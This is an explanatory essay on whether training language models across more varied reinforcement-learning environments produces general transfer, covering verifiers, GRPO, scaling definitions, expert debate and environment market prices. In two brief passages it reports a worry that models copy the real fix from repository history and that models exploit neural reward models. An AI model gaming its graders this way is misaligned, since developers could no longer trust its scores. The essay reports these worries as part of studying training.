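# Scaling the diversity of reinforcement-learning environments as a route to broad transfer

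## What reinforcement-learning environments are and what counts as transfer

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a training method in which a system acts, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text. An RL environment is a task setting with a starting state, a set of allowed actions or tools, rules for how the state changes, and a way to score the outcome. The first environments for language models covered mathematics and programming. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and environment companies for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, report that labs have since expanded into office work, where models practise in copies of spreadsheet programs, shopping sites and financial terminals.

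Researchers disagree about what a model gains from each additional environment. It might acquire general skill that lets it handle tools and jobs for which nobody has built an environment. Or it might learn only the specific skills it practises, in which case every new kind of work needs its own environment. Scores on practised tasks cannot distinguish these possibilities, because they would rise in either case. Only transfer can, meaning improvement on tasks the model was not trained on, caused by training on other tasks.

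### A repository with a bug

A repository stores a software project's code and its history. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned 11 public Python repositories into 2,438 training tasks. Each task starts from a snapshot of a repository from when someone reported a problem, with all the supporting software installed. The model also gets the text of the report, about 240 words on average. A typical snapshot has some 340,000 lines of code, and the human developer's fix touched about 70 of them, so finding the right place to edit is a good part of the task.

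The actions are commands typed into a terminal and edits to files. The rules are how the operating system and Python respond, so a deleted file stays deleted, and a program with a typing error prints an error message and stops. Real software already provides these rules, but builders have to write the rules for an imitation shopping site themselves. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many such imitations are too buggy to be useful.

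The verifier scores each attempt automatically, in this case by running a test suite. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes a typical arrangement. The model has up to 200 turns to work and submit its solution. The repository's tests then run, and the attempt succeeds if the right tests have gone from failing to passing. In SWE-Gym, an average task has ten tests that must change in this way, out of about 760 in the suite. This kind of verifier checks the result but not how the model reached it. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried that models would look up the real fix in later versions of the code, which a careless builder may have left in the repository's history.

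A language model only produces text, so it needs software, called a harness, to carry out its commands. The harness shows the model what has happened so far, picks the command out of its reply, runs it and adds the output to the record. The explainer *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* counts the harness as part of the environment. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts everything outside the agent as part of the environment. Distinguishing the harness from the environment is still useful because developers can run the same repository under several harnesses, as the INTELLECT-3 team did with two.

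Environments outside programming can have the same parts. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives the example of a simulated customer who wants to return a purchase. The state is the shop's database, and the actions are looking up orders, issuing refunds and writing to the customer. The shop's return policy limits what the model may do. At the end, the verifier checks that the database contains what it should and that the model followed the policy.

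### One training step

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) is training on attempts that a program can mark right or wrong. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term. Before that, researchers usually scored answers with a reward model, a second neural network that imitates human judgements of quality. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them during long training runs.

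Suppose now that a model makes eight complete attempts, or rollouts, at one bug. Sampling is partly random, so the attempts differ. Three pass the tests and get a reward of 1; five fail and get 0. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives each rollout *i* an advantage that depends on how it did relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here *r* is the rollout's reward, while μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in the group. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each failed one gets −0.375/0.484 ≈ −0.77. If only one rollout had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a success affects the update more when it is rare.

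The training program then adjusts the model's weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over many tasks:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

*G* is the number of rollouts in the group, here eight. The ratio ρ is the probability of rollout *i* under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. Raising ρ increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative, so training makes the three successful rollouts more likely and the five failures less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to move ρ much beyond a narrow band around 1 in a single step. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, and some developers leave it out. Every action in a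 rollout gets the same advantage, including pointless actions in a successful attempt, so training needs many repetitions to distinguish the actions that mattered.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, for example, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in SciWorld, a text simulation of a science laboratory. Its success rate stayed near zero even after extensive RL, so they had to show it expert demonstrations first. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

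In practice, each training step processes many groups at once. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) trains a small robot-control model on 16 task instances per iteration, with eight attempts at each, or 128 attempts. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues used 32 questions per step, with 16 attempts at each, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

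### What the model brings to RL

This kind of RL comes late in training. The model first goes through pretraining, where it learns most of what it knows by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), that corpus usually contains almost no examples of an agent at work. Developers of leading coding models therefore add a midtraining stage, with hundreds of billions of tokens (word fragments) of long documents and recorded agent sessions. A shorter round of supervised fine-tuning on worked examples usually follows, which teaches the model to issue commands in the right format and to succeed occasionally before RL begins. This order is not fixed. For example, Guo and colleagues applied RL to DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly after pretraining.

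Text that a model was trained on before RL may explain why it does well in an environment it never practised in. A high score on an unfamiliar task is therefore not enough to show transfer from RL. Showing transfer requires comparing the model's scores on that task before and after the RL stage.

### More rollouts, more tasks, more environments

When a developer reports training on more RL data, the model may have made more attempts at the same bugs, faced more bugs in the same repositories, or worked in more environments. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, call these trajectory scaling, task scaling and environment scaling, and criticize the field for using "environment scaling" to refer to all three.

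They define an environment as an executable set of rules that determines which actions are available, how the state changes, what the agent observes and what feedback it receives. A task is a goal within those rules, with its constraints, initial conditions and a test of success. Adding tasks changes what the agent should achieve under the same rules, while adding environments changes how the world responds to its actions. Two programs count as one environment, however different their code, if no way of acting would let the agent tell them apart by their observations and feedback. A new environment must also be reusable, so that an agent can make repeated attempts in it. They therefore class a system called Infinite Web as task scaling, because its checks only ensure that the pages and paths needed for particular tasks work.

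*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts the same three quantities but splits environment diversity into two kinds. World diversity is the number of distinct underlying worlds, such as repositories, apps or websites. Structural diversity is the number of distinct sets of tools, rules and scoring interfaces, whatever their content. The two schemes agree on most cases but differ on a common one.

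| What the developer adds | Zhang and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Eight more attempts at the same bug | Trajectory scaling | More trajectories |
| Another bug in the same repository | Task scaling | More tasks |
| Another repository, with the same tools and test runner | Task scaling, read strictly | A new world |
| The same repository, with different tools or test reports | Environment scaling | A new structure |

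The third row treats a repository's files as initial conditions, because their contents are new but the terminal and the test runner behave as before. The distinction matters because He and colleagues measured a larger gain from new worlds than from new structures.

Published counts need the same care, because a total of several thousand environments may mean that a model has seen thousands of worlds or only ten. *R2E-Gym* (2025) lists 4,578 "executable environments", which come from 10 repositories. SWE-Gym would have 2,438 environments if counted the same way, though Pan and colleagues call them tasks, and nearly a third of them come from one library, pandas. Hugging Face's *Environments* catalogue includes a collection with 1,000 synthetic environments (ones that a model wrote or simulates) and 10,000 tasks, about ten per environment. The robot model in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* trained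 on 45 task instances, made up of nine tasks with five random variations each.

### Three distances of transfer

If a model has practised shopping on a copy of Amazon, the nearest test of transfer is a held-out task, such as a purchase on the same site that was not part of its training. A held-out environment is a new environment of a familiar kind, such as a copy of eBay. A held-out domain is a new kind of activity, such as solving mathematical problems. These examples come from Liu and colleagues, who class the eBay test as near transfer and the mathematics test as far transfer. They add that much of the published evidence that "RL generalizes" concerns near transfer.

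Success on held-out tasks is weak evidence of success in held-out domains because almost everything except the task stays the same as in training. A model trained on a shopping site can get better at new purchases by learning where the site puts its filters, which commands the harness accepts, or how the search function mishandles certain words. This is real learning, but it doesn't help with mathematics. Scores on held-out tasks and in held-out domains can even move in opposite directions. In preliminary experiments with several environments, Liu and colleagues saw performance in the unseen environments fall during RL while scores in the practised one rose.

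A held-out environment is a harder test, but its results can still be ambiguous. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 491 successful attempts by stronger models in SWE-Gym, and the model's success rate on a standard bug-fixing test rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. None of the test's repositories appear in SWE-Gym. This training was imitation rather than RL, but it raises the same question about transfer. Some of the gain may reflect better debugging, and some probably reflects better use of the harness, which was the same in training and testing. Before fine-tuning, the model got stuck repeating an action in 29.4% of the test's tasks, and fine-tuning made such loops rarer. A test with a different harness would help separate the two effects.

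The distance between training and test can vary even within one study. He et al. tested their coding models on repositories absent from training, but their web models only on new tasks, so the two sets of "held-out" scores measure different kinds of transfer.

DeepSeek-R1, the finished model that Guo and colleagues built after R1-Zero, shows that RL can improve some skills more than others. After RL that included contest problems, it outperformed about 96% of human competitors on the programming-contest site Codeforces. It showed no large improvement over its predecessor on software-engineering tests, which involve repairing existing projects. Guo and colleagues had done little RL on such tasks because each attempt took so long to evaluate. The model also could not use a search engine or a calculator. They expected to fix this in the next version because an environment for tool use "is not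 hard to build".

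## The case that enough variety will produce general competence

The DeepSeek team planned to build an environment to teach its model a missing skill. Anthropic, by contrast, does not try to teach a model every skill through RL, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He said the company trains on many kinds of tasks because it expects the model to generalize to others, as models trained on text had already done.

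### From fiction to the web

Amodei's example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early language models that OpenAI built while he worked there. GPT-1 was trained on a fairly small collection of literary text, which Amodei remembers as fan fiction. He says that at the time, getting better at predicting one such collection did not make a model much better at predicting other kinds of writing. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, which covered far more subjects and styles, and models began to generalize. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern by doing a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

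He thinks RL is now going through the same change. Developers started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. He expects generalization to increase as the range widens. The comparison has a weakness, because GPT-2 differed from GPT-1 in more than breadth. It also had more than ten times as many weights and learned from more text.

Amodei would probably not mind that objection, because he credits several ingredients at once. In a 2017 internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he argued that clever new methods matter very little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of techniques that keep the calculation numerically stable. Predicting text and pursuing a goal for reward are both objectives that can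 keep scaling, so he calls the supposed difference between RL and pretraining a red herring.

Amodei concedes it is puzzling that models need trillions of words and people do not. He answers that evolution supplied much of what is in a person's brain, while a model starts from random weights. Training would then correspond to something between evolution and a human lifetime of learning. In-context learning, in which a trained model learns from the material in its input, would be closer to how a person picks things up on the spot. Amodei says that models are already very good at this when they can take in a million tokens.

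### Work that a program cannot mark

So far RL has relied mainly on tasks that a program can grade. For variety to produce general competence, skill has to carry over to work that no program can grade, such as planning a mission to Mars, discovering something like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Amodei gives these examples and says that any fundamental doubt he has is about them. He puts the chance that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and he is more confident about programming. He says that Anthropic already sees substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He can imagine a partial failure in which models master everything verifiable and many of those skills carry over, but some unverifiable work stays out of reach.

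Patel objected that if models really generalized, Amodei would have no reason to single out verifiable tasks, because people get better at both verifiable and unverifiable ones. Amodei replied that generalization is a matter of degree. His evidence is hard for outsiders to weigh because developers also train models on subjective rewards, such as human ratings of answers. A model that writes better after RL may have learned this from the ratings rather than from training on mathematics.

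Other researchers report the same kind of transfer. In September 2026 Patel hosted a second discussion, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, said there that RL already produces generalization in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, was more careful. According to the Chinese transcript in Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), he said that training on a task reliably improves performance on it, but that the most important advances have tended to come from generalization that researchers had no reason to expect. His examples included next-word prediction, which taught models to do tasks that require deep understanding, and the transfer from verifiable tasks to less verifiable ones.

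Schulman said that past pleasant surprises are some reason for optimism but don't help anyone predict the next one. He also described a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then starts to seem dumb after a month or so. Millidge describes a way progress might stall that is close to what critics of environment scaling fear. AI would become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, but a gap would persist between that and the real world. He thinks this is unlikely.

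In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credited a powerful general model and said that running many agents together contributed at most 10%, according to Xu Chao's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* ("88 hours equal 4,000 years of one person's thinking!"). But mathematics is one of the domains that models have practised most, and its results are unusually easy to check. The solution shows that models can solve very difficult problems in a practised domain, but it does not show how well that ability transfers to less familiar ones.

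Some developers train models directly on unverifiable work instead of waiting for skills to transfer to it. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained by RL on professional tasks such as writing diligence memos and chronologies for lawsuits. The company reports that the model beat the open model it started from by 4.1 points on average across six benchmarks of office work. RL can evidently improve performance on work that a test suite can't check. However, Paper Instruments says that developers have to design the reward for open-ended work task by task, and transfer would save that labour.

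### The "GPT-3 moment"

Eight months before Amodei's interview, the founders of a start-up called Mechanize made a similar argument and included numerical estimates. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) draw an analogy with the next model in OpenAI's series. Before GPT-3, developers usually got the best results by pretraining a model on general text and then fine-tuning it for each task. GPT-3 often did better than these specialized models after seeing just a few examples in its input. They argue that RL is still at the earlier stage, because developers train models on narrow tasks in specialized environments and the resulting skills break down outside the situations the models practised. They predict that training across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to new tasks. Like Amodei, they don't expect training to cover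 everything, but they expect it to produce a good in-context learner.

They then estimate how much practice this would take, measured by how long people would need to do the same tasks. Their starting point is DeepSeek-R1, which they say trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes per problem, that comes to

$$600{,}000 \times 5\ \text{minutes} = 50{,}000\ \text{hours} \approx 5.7\ \text{years}$$

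of continuous effort, which they round to six years. They put the computation in R1's RL stage at about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Matching what leading developers spend on pretraining would take about 6 × 10²⁶, or a thousand times as much. If everything else stays in proportion, the model needs a thousand times as much practice material, or about 6,000 years.

The proportion is the uncertain part. RL computation is roughly a product of four quantities:

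$$\text{compute} \approx \text{tasks} \times \text{passes through the tasks} \times \text{attempts per pass} \times \text{compute per attempt}$$

A developer could spend a thousand times more without adding any tasks, by making a thousand times as many attempts at the existing ones. If attempts per pass rose tenfold, the same budget would need only 600 years of material. Barnett and colleagues assume that passes and attempts stay as they were for R1, admit that there is little data on this, and settle on 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. They compare this with the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V. They estimate that writing out GPT-3's training text by hand would take somewhat longer, tens of thousands of years.

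Ten thousand years of continuous effort is about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks that each take a person eight hours. SWE-Gym has 2,438 tasks. But the estimate measures the amount of practice, while the argument depends on variety, and a developer could in principle collect 10,000 years' worth of tasks from a handful of repositories. The essay's figure for variety, "thousands of diverse environments", is a forecast that doesn't follow from this calculation.

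### Replication training

Nobody could write 11 million tasks by hand. Barnett and colleagues point out that language-model developers didn't write their training text either, but used books, articles and forum posts that already existed. They propose using existing software in the same way, through what they call replication training. The model gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write its own version, which is graded on whether it behaves identically to the original.

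They suggest starting with small command-line tools, such as ones that implement obscure encryption algorithms. A builder can check the model's copy by giving it and the original the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Later tasks could involve websites, professional software and games, and the largest would be comparable to a month of human work. They hope to teach skills that are useful beyond encryption. A model that has to reproduce 10,000 lines of code from a specification must read instructions closely, carry them out exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes, and keep working when a result only looks good enough.

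The essay describes the limits of replication training. Writing tests thorough enough to catch every difference between two programs takes a lot of engineering. Copying software exactly is also an unusual job, although companies do it when they move old software to a new system. The three founders doubt that replication training would be enough to automate all labour. A model trained this way might complete complex software projects from precise designs but still lack competence in management, or in planning outside software.

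This last concession is in some tension with the essay's promise of "task-agnostic" ability. Replication training would provide enormous world diversity, since every program is different, but much less structural diversity, because the model always gets a specification, writes code and has its output compared with the original's. If such training did produce general competence, at least some of that competence should extend to management and planning. The founders seem to expect strong transfer within software and weaker transfer beyond it.

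They also have a commercial interest in the argument. Mechanize says it builds RL environments and sells them to the leading AI labs. TechBriefly's *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (2025) reported that Anthropic was already working with it, though both companies declined to comment. In the same report, Barnett said that Mechanize prefers a few high-fidelity environments to the large volumes that bigger suppliers offer. This could be a sensible way for a small company to start, but it is not yet the mass production that the essay calls for. The company also does more than copy programs. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes simulated workplaces with email, chat and browsers, which the founders believe will eventually be enough to train agents for any job done on a computer. Patel, who questions the argument, also has a financial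 interest in Mechanize, as the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists him among its investors.

### How far the comparison with pretraining holds

Both versions of the argument assume that environments can play the role that web text played. Text already existed, and it needed no verifier because the next word in a document is the correct answer. It was also varied without anyone planning it. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that scaling on web text worked because almost every new page, once duplicates were removed, contained something new, so models could not simply memorize. But developers have to choose which environments to build, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that they base those choices on the benchmarks they want to do well on.

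Optimists can reply that text needed choosing too. By Vedder's figures, one widely used cleaning of a web crawl cut it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, about an eighth of its size. But filtering text takes far less work than building environments, so the better reply is that machines can now do much of the building. *CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) presents a system that resembles replication training. AI agents explore an existing codebase, write a specification of something it does, and create tests by running the original code. They then discard faulty tasks, partly by having models attempt them repeatedly. The only task-specific material the system needs is the source code.

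The result was 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases in 23 programming languages. That is fewer than two tasks per codebase, compared with more than 200 per repository in SWE-Gym, so this method adds codebases almost as fast as it adds tasks. RL on these tasks improved MiMo-V2.5 on all five benchmarks Luo used, with reported gains of 11.7% on one for repairing reported issues and 17% on one for building whole programs. These gains probably include some transfer, since repairing an issue differs from implementing a specified function, but all of it is within software. The method has less suitable material outside software, because a legal memo or a hiring decision leaves behind a document that can't be run to check whether another one is equally good.

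RL also gets much less information from each piece of practice. In pretraining, the model receives a correction at every token. In RLVR a whole rollout yields one pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. For a task that the model passes with probability *p*, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This gives about 0.95 bits per attempt when the model passes three times in eight, and about 0.14 bits when it passes one time in fifty. Critics conclude that RL uses computing power very inefficiently.

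According to Zhang, Millidge answers that the single bit has little noise. When a model imitates worked examples, it has to match every token, including many that don't matter, and this noise drowns out the useful part. RL conveys only whether the answer was right. He adds that RL doesn't have to teach behaviour from scratch, because midtraining on large amounts of synthetic reasoning has already brought the model about 80% of the way to its final state. That explains how a weak signal can be enough, but it also implies that much of the model's competence comes from the training before RL.

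A similar objection to next-word prediction was reasonable but turned out to be wrong, which is a reason not to trust this kind of objection too much. Schulman said that in OpenAI's early days there was an intuition that next-word prediction would never lead to intelligence, because the important parts of language make up such a small share of the score that noise would swamp them.

Researchers had published curves showing how prediction error in pretraining fell as computation grew over many orders of magnitude. Patel told Amodei that the public knew of no such scaling law for RL, though researchers have since fitted some. Amodei replied that other companies had published mathematics contest scores that rose log-linearly with training, meaning that each tenfold increase in training added about the same number of points. He said that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of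 RL tasks.

This is good evidence that RL keeps working as developers spend more on it, but it is weaker evidence of generalization. The pretraining curves measured error on unseen text covering most subjects, whereas a curve for mathematics contests shows improvement only at mathematics contests. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten and took part in the September discussion, described how averaging could produce a steady rise. A model's pass rate on a single task may jump suddenly from 0.5% to 90%, but the average over dozens of such jumps looks smooth. O'Neill thinks generalization to longer tasks also contributes, but averaging alone would produce a smooth curve even if the model learned its tasks one at a time.

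## The case that building environments one by one reveals a generalization gap

Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the effort going into RL environments is a sign that models generalize poorly. A supply chain of companies was teaching models to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, because they can learn an unfamiliar one when a job requires it.

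He concludes from this that either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which makes teaching them these skills in advance pointless, or they won't, and human-level AI is not near. By human-level AI he means roughly a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects one within a decade or two, so he is arguing against people who expect it much sooner and are also enthusiastic about scaling up RL.

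Patel thinks robotics shows the problem most clearly. A person with very little training can do useful work by operating existing robots remotely, so the hardware is good enough. A model that learned as people do would solve most of the remaining problem. Because no such model exists, developers have to visit a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes and folding laundry.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong. Patel expects learning on the job to improve gradually, with a first version in 2026 and human-level ability perhaps five to ten years later. Skills taught in advance would be useful throughout that period. Amodei and the founders of Mechanize would also reject the choice between practising and learning on the job, since they expect practising to lead to learning on the job.

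The second half depends on how much of a job a worker has to learn while doing it. Patel thinks it is a lot, and gives the example of a biologist who identifies cells on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. Someone who thinks training can cover most of a job beforehand would not accept that human-level AI must be far off.

Some people who expect rapid progress say that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn better. Patel replies that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill at making PowerPoint slides. He infers that if labs train models to make slides anyway, they must expect models to remain poor at generalizing and at learning on the job.

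### Two programming students

In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug. The model agrees but introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, it apologizes and brings back the first one. Models that did this were also doing very well on difficult tests.

He suggested two explanations. RL may make models too narrowly focused, or developers who want good scores at release may design environments around the tests, perhaps without quite meaning to. The second explanation also requires models to generalize poorly. Otherwise, practice on tasks that resemble the tests would make them good at real work too.

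Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models resemble the first student, but more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and generate variations.

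A student who does very well after 100 hours is probably more talented, and talent alone could explain the better career, so the story doesn't show that long practice makes anyone narrow. When Patel asked what the second student had done before those 100 hours, Sutskever answered that such people have an "it" factor. Students also differ from models because someone who spends 10,000 hours on contests gives up 10,000 hours of other experience, whereas a lab can train the same model on contests and on thousands of other things.

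Sutskever's stronger argument is that people learn so efficiently because they have a better way of learning, and not just more built-in knowledge. Evolution could explain their skill at seeing and moving, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are recent, and people still learn them from far less practice than models need. This conflicts with Amodei's explanation, which relied on evolution. His inference isn't certain, since mathematics may rely on older abilities that evolution shaped. But if Sutskever is right, adding environments could keep raising scores without making models learn as efficiently as people.

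Patel described two options for developers if excelling at contests doesn't give a model good judgement about real software. They can build more environments that train that judgement, or look for a method that lets a model learn from one environment and improve at something else.

### Expert data and the size of the world

Millidge said in September 2026 that RL already generalizes in practice, but he was more doubtful a year earlier. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all the difference to a larger dataset that is much closer to the skills developers measure. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth.

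Millidge says developers have spent billions of dollars on experts who write questions and worked answers. They also buy exact copies of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon, with recordings of people using them. This reminded him of expert systems, earlier AI programs whose builders wrote specialists' reasoning as code. He became slightly more inclined to expect human-level AI to arrive later, because a system that needs so much prepared material seemed to lack "the critical core of learning". He also thought that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

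Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment. Researchers could train model designs from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year, with the same amount of compute, and see where the gains came from. Patel later reported a similar experiment on pretraining, which compared improvements in models since GPT-2 with improvements in web data since 2019. On what he calls a naive interpretation, most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. That supports Millidge's claim about data but not his conclusion about learning, since models might improve by generalizing from better data.

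Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objected more broadly, telling Patel in September 2025 that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, finds a solution to the training problems, but Sutton argues that nothing in it favours solutions that also work on new problems. He credits good generalization to researchers, who keep adjusting the system until it generalizes well. When Patel pointed out that models had progressed from simple sums to Olympiad mathematics, Sutton replied that nobody knows what the models had already been trained on, and that a problem that can be solved in only one way doesn't test generalization.

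Taken literally, Sutton's claim is too strong. RL on the CodeMidas tasks, for instance, improved a model on five separate programming benchmarks. His claim is also hard to test if researchers get the credit for every success. Who gets the credit matters little for environment scaling, because adding environments is one of the adjustments researchers make.

Sutton also objects that training done in advance can't cover everything. People become useful at work by learning about particular clients, colleagues and habits, and he says the world is too big for anyone to supply all of this beforehand. He calls this the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he calls synthetic data a big mistake and says that any simulation of the world is "microscopic". Javed, his former student, adds that people are the bottleneck, because somebody has to decide which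 simulated data are worth generating. The two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning.

Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, replied that several self-driving car companies had trained mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed said that engineers had to correct those simulators whenever real driving exposed a mistake, and that agents should learn and correct their own simulators. He thus accepts that built environments can produce real competence when a problem is valuable enough to justify the engineering. He also has no objection to extensive training before release, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards.

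### What labs buy and what they pay

Patel's slides argument depends on what labs buy. According to Barber and Denain, coding was still a major source of demand in January 2026, and work in business software was growing quickly. Typical tasks included filing expense reports, updating customer records and, as in Patel's example, making slides from a brief. One founder told them that labs concentrate on work that is both valuable and easy to quantify. Their interviewees and published sources gave these prices:

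| Item | Approximate price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | $2,400 |
| Typical supplier contract | Six to seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Mechanize's computing estimate implies that training on a task can cost more than writing it, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

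In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) count more than 35 companies selling environments. They believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers, partly to encourage competition and lower prices. OpenAI seems to use fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. It has bought copies of hundreds of websites to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a browser. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost only $6 million, and developers can reuse them for later models. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams choose what to buy.

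Suppliers have since begun to simulate whole workplaces. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes simulated firms with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack conversations. Another start-up, Deeptune, recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data, bought Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said then that models can learn almost any task that people can clearly define and score, so the environments have become the constraint. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a company that pays professionals in fields including accounting, human resources and healthcare administration to rebuild their own jobs as simulations.

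Foody has environments to sell, but his description of the market is close to Patel's, because each task needs its own definition and score.

Total spending is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In the abstract of a conference talk, *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the venture investor Brian Zhan says leading labs are budgeting billions. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic") that Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from foundation-model developers. That revenue covers much more than environments, since Mercor also sells expert feedback and model evaluations.

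These sums are small next to the cost of computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A billion dollars a year would be about a fortieth of that rate. At $200 to $2,000 per task, it would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if the lab spent all of it on tasks. Even 5 million is less than half of the 11 million tasks that Mechanize's estimate implies.

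### The argument from purchases

Patel's inference from purchases to poor generalization needs three premises:

1. Labs pay to train models on particular office skills, such as making slides.
2. A lab that expected its models to generalize well, or to learn on the job soon, would not pay for this.
3. Labs can predict how well their models will generalize.

If all three are true, models will probably continue to generalize poorly.

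Market evidence supports the first premise. Kourabi and Patel say that the improvements companies advertise in making PowerPoint decks and Excel sheets come directly from additional RL.

The second premise is much weaker. One reason is that a lab can teach a common skill once and give it to every copy of the model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that making good slides takes a $300,000 environment and 1,000 tasks, each costing $2,000 to write and $2,400 to train on:

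$$\$300{,}000 + 1{,}000 \times (\$2{,}000 + \$2{,}400) = \$4.7\ \text{million}$$

Spread over a million deployments, that is $4.70 each. A model that could learn to make slides at work might still use more than $4.70 of computing power and staff time to do so. Patel accepts this reasoning for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but he answers that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one company, which a lab can't teach in advance.

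He could also answer that a model that learned like a person could master slides in one office and share the skill with every other copy, without 1,000 expert-written tasks. Sutton expects digital agents to learn something once and copy the result, and Patel expects future agents to merge what they learn. So the saving explains why a lab would teach slides once, but not why the teaching takes so much specially prepared practice. The need for that practice suggests current models learn inefficiently, but we can infer little from it about whether practice in enough environments would make them better learners.

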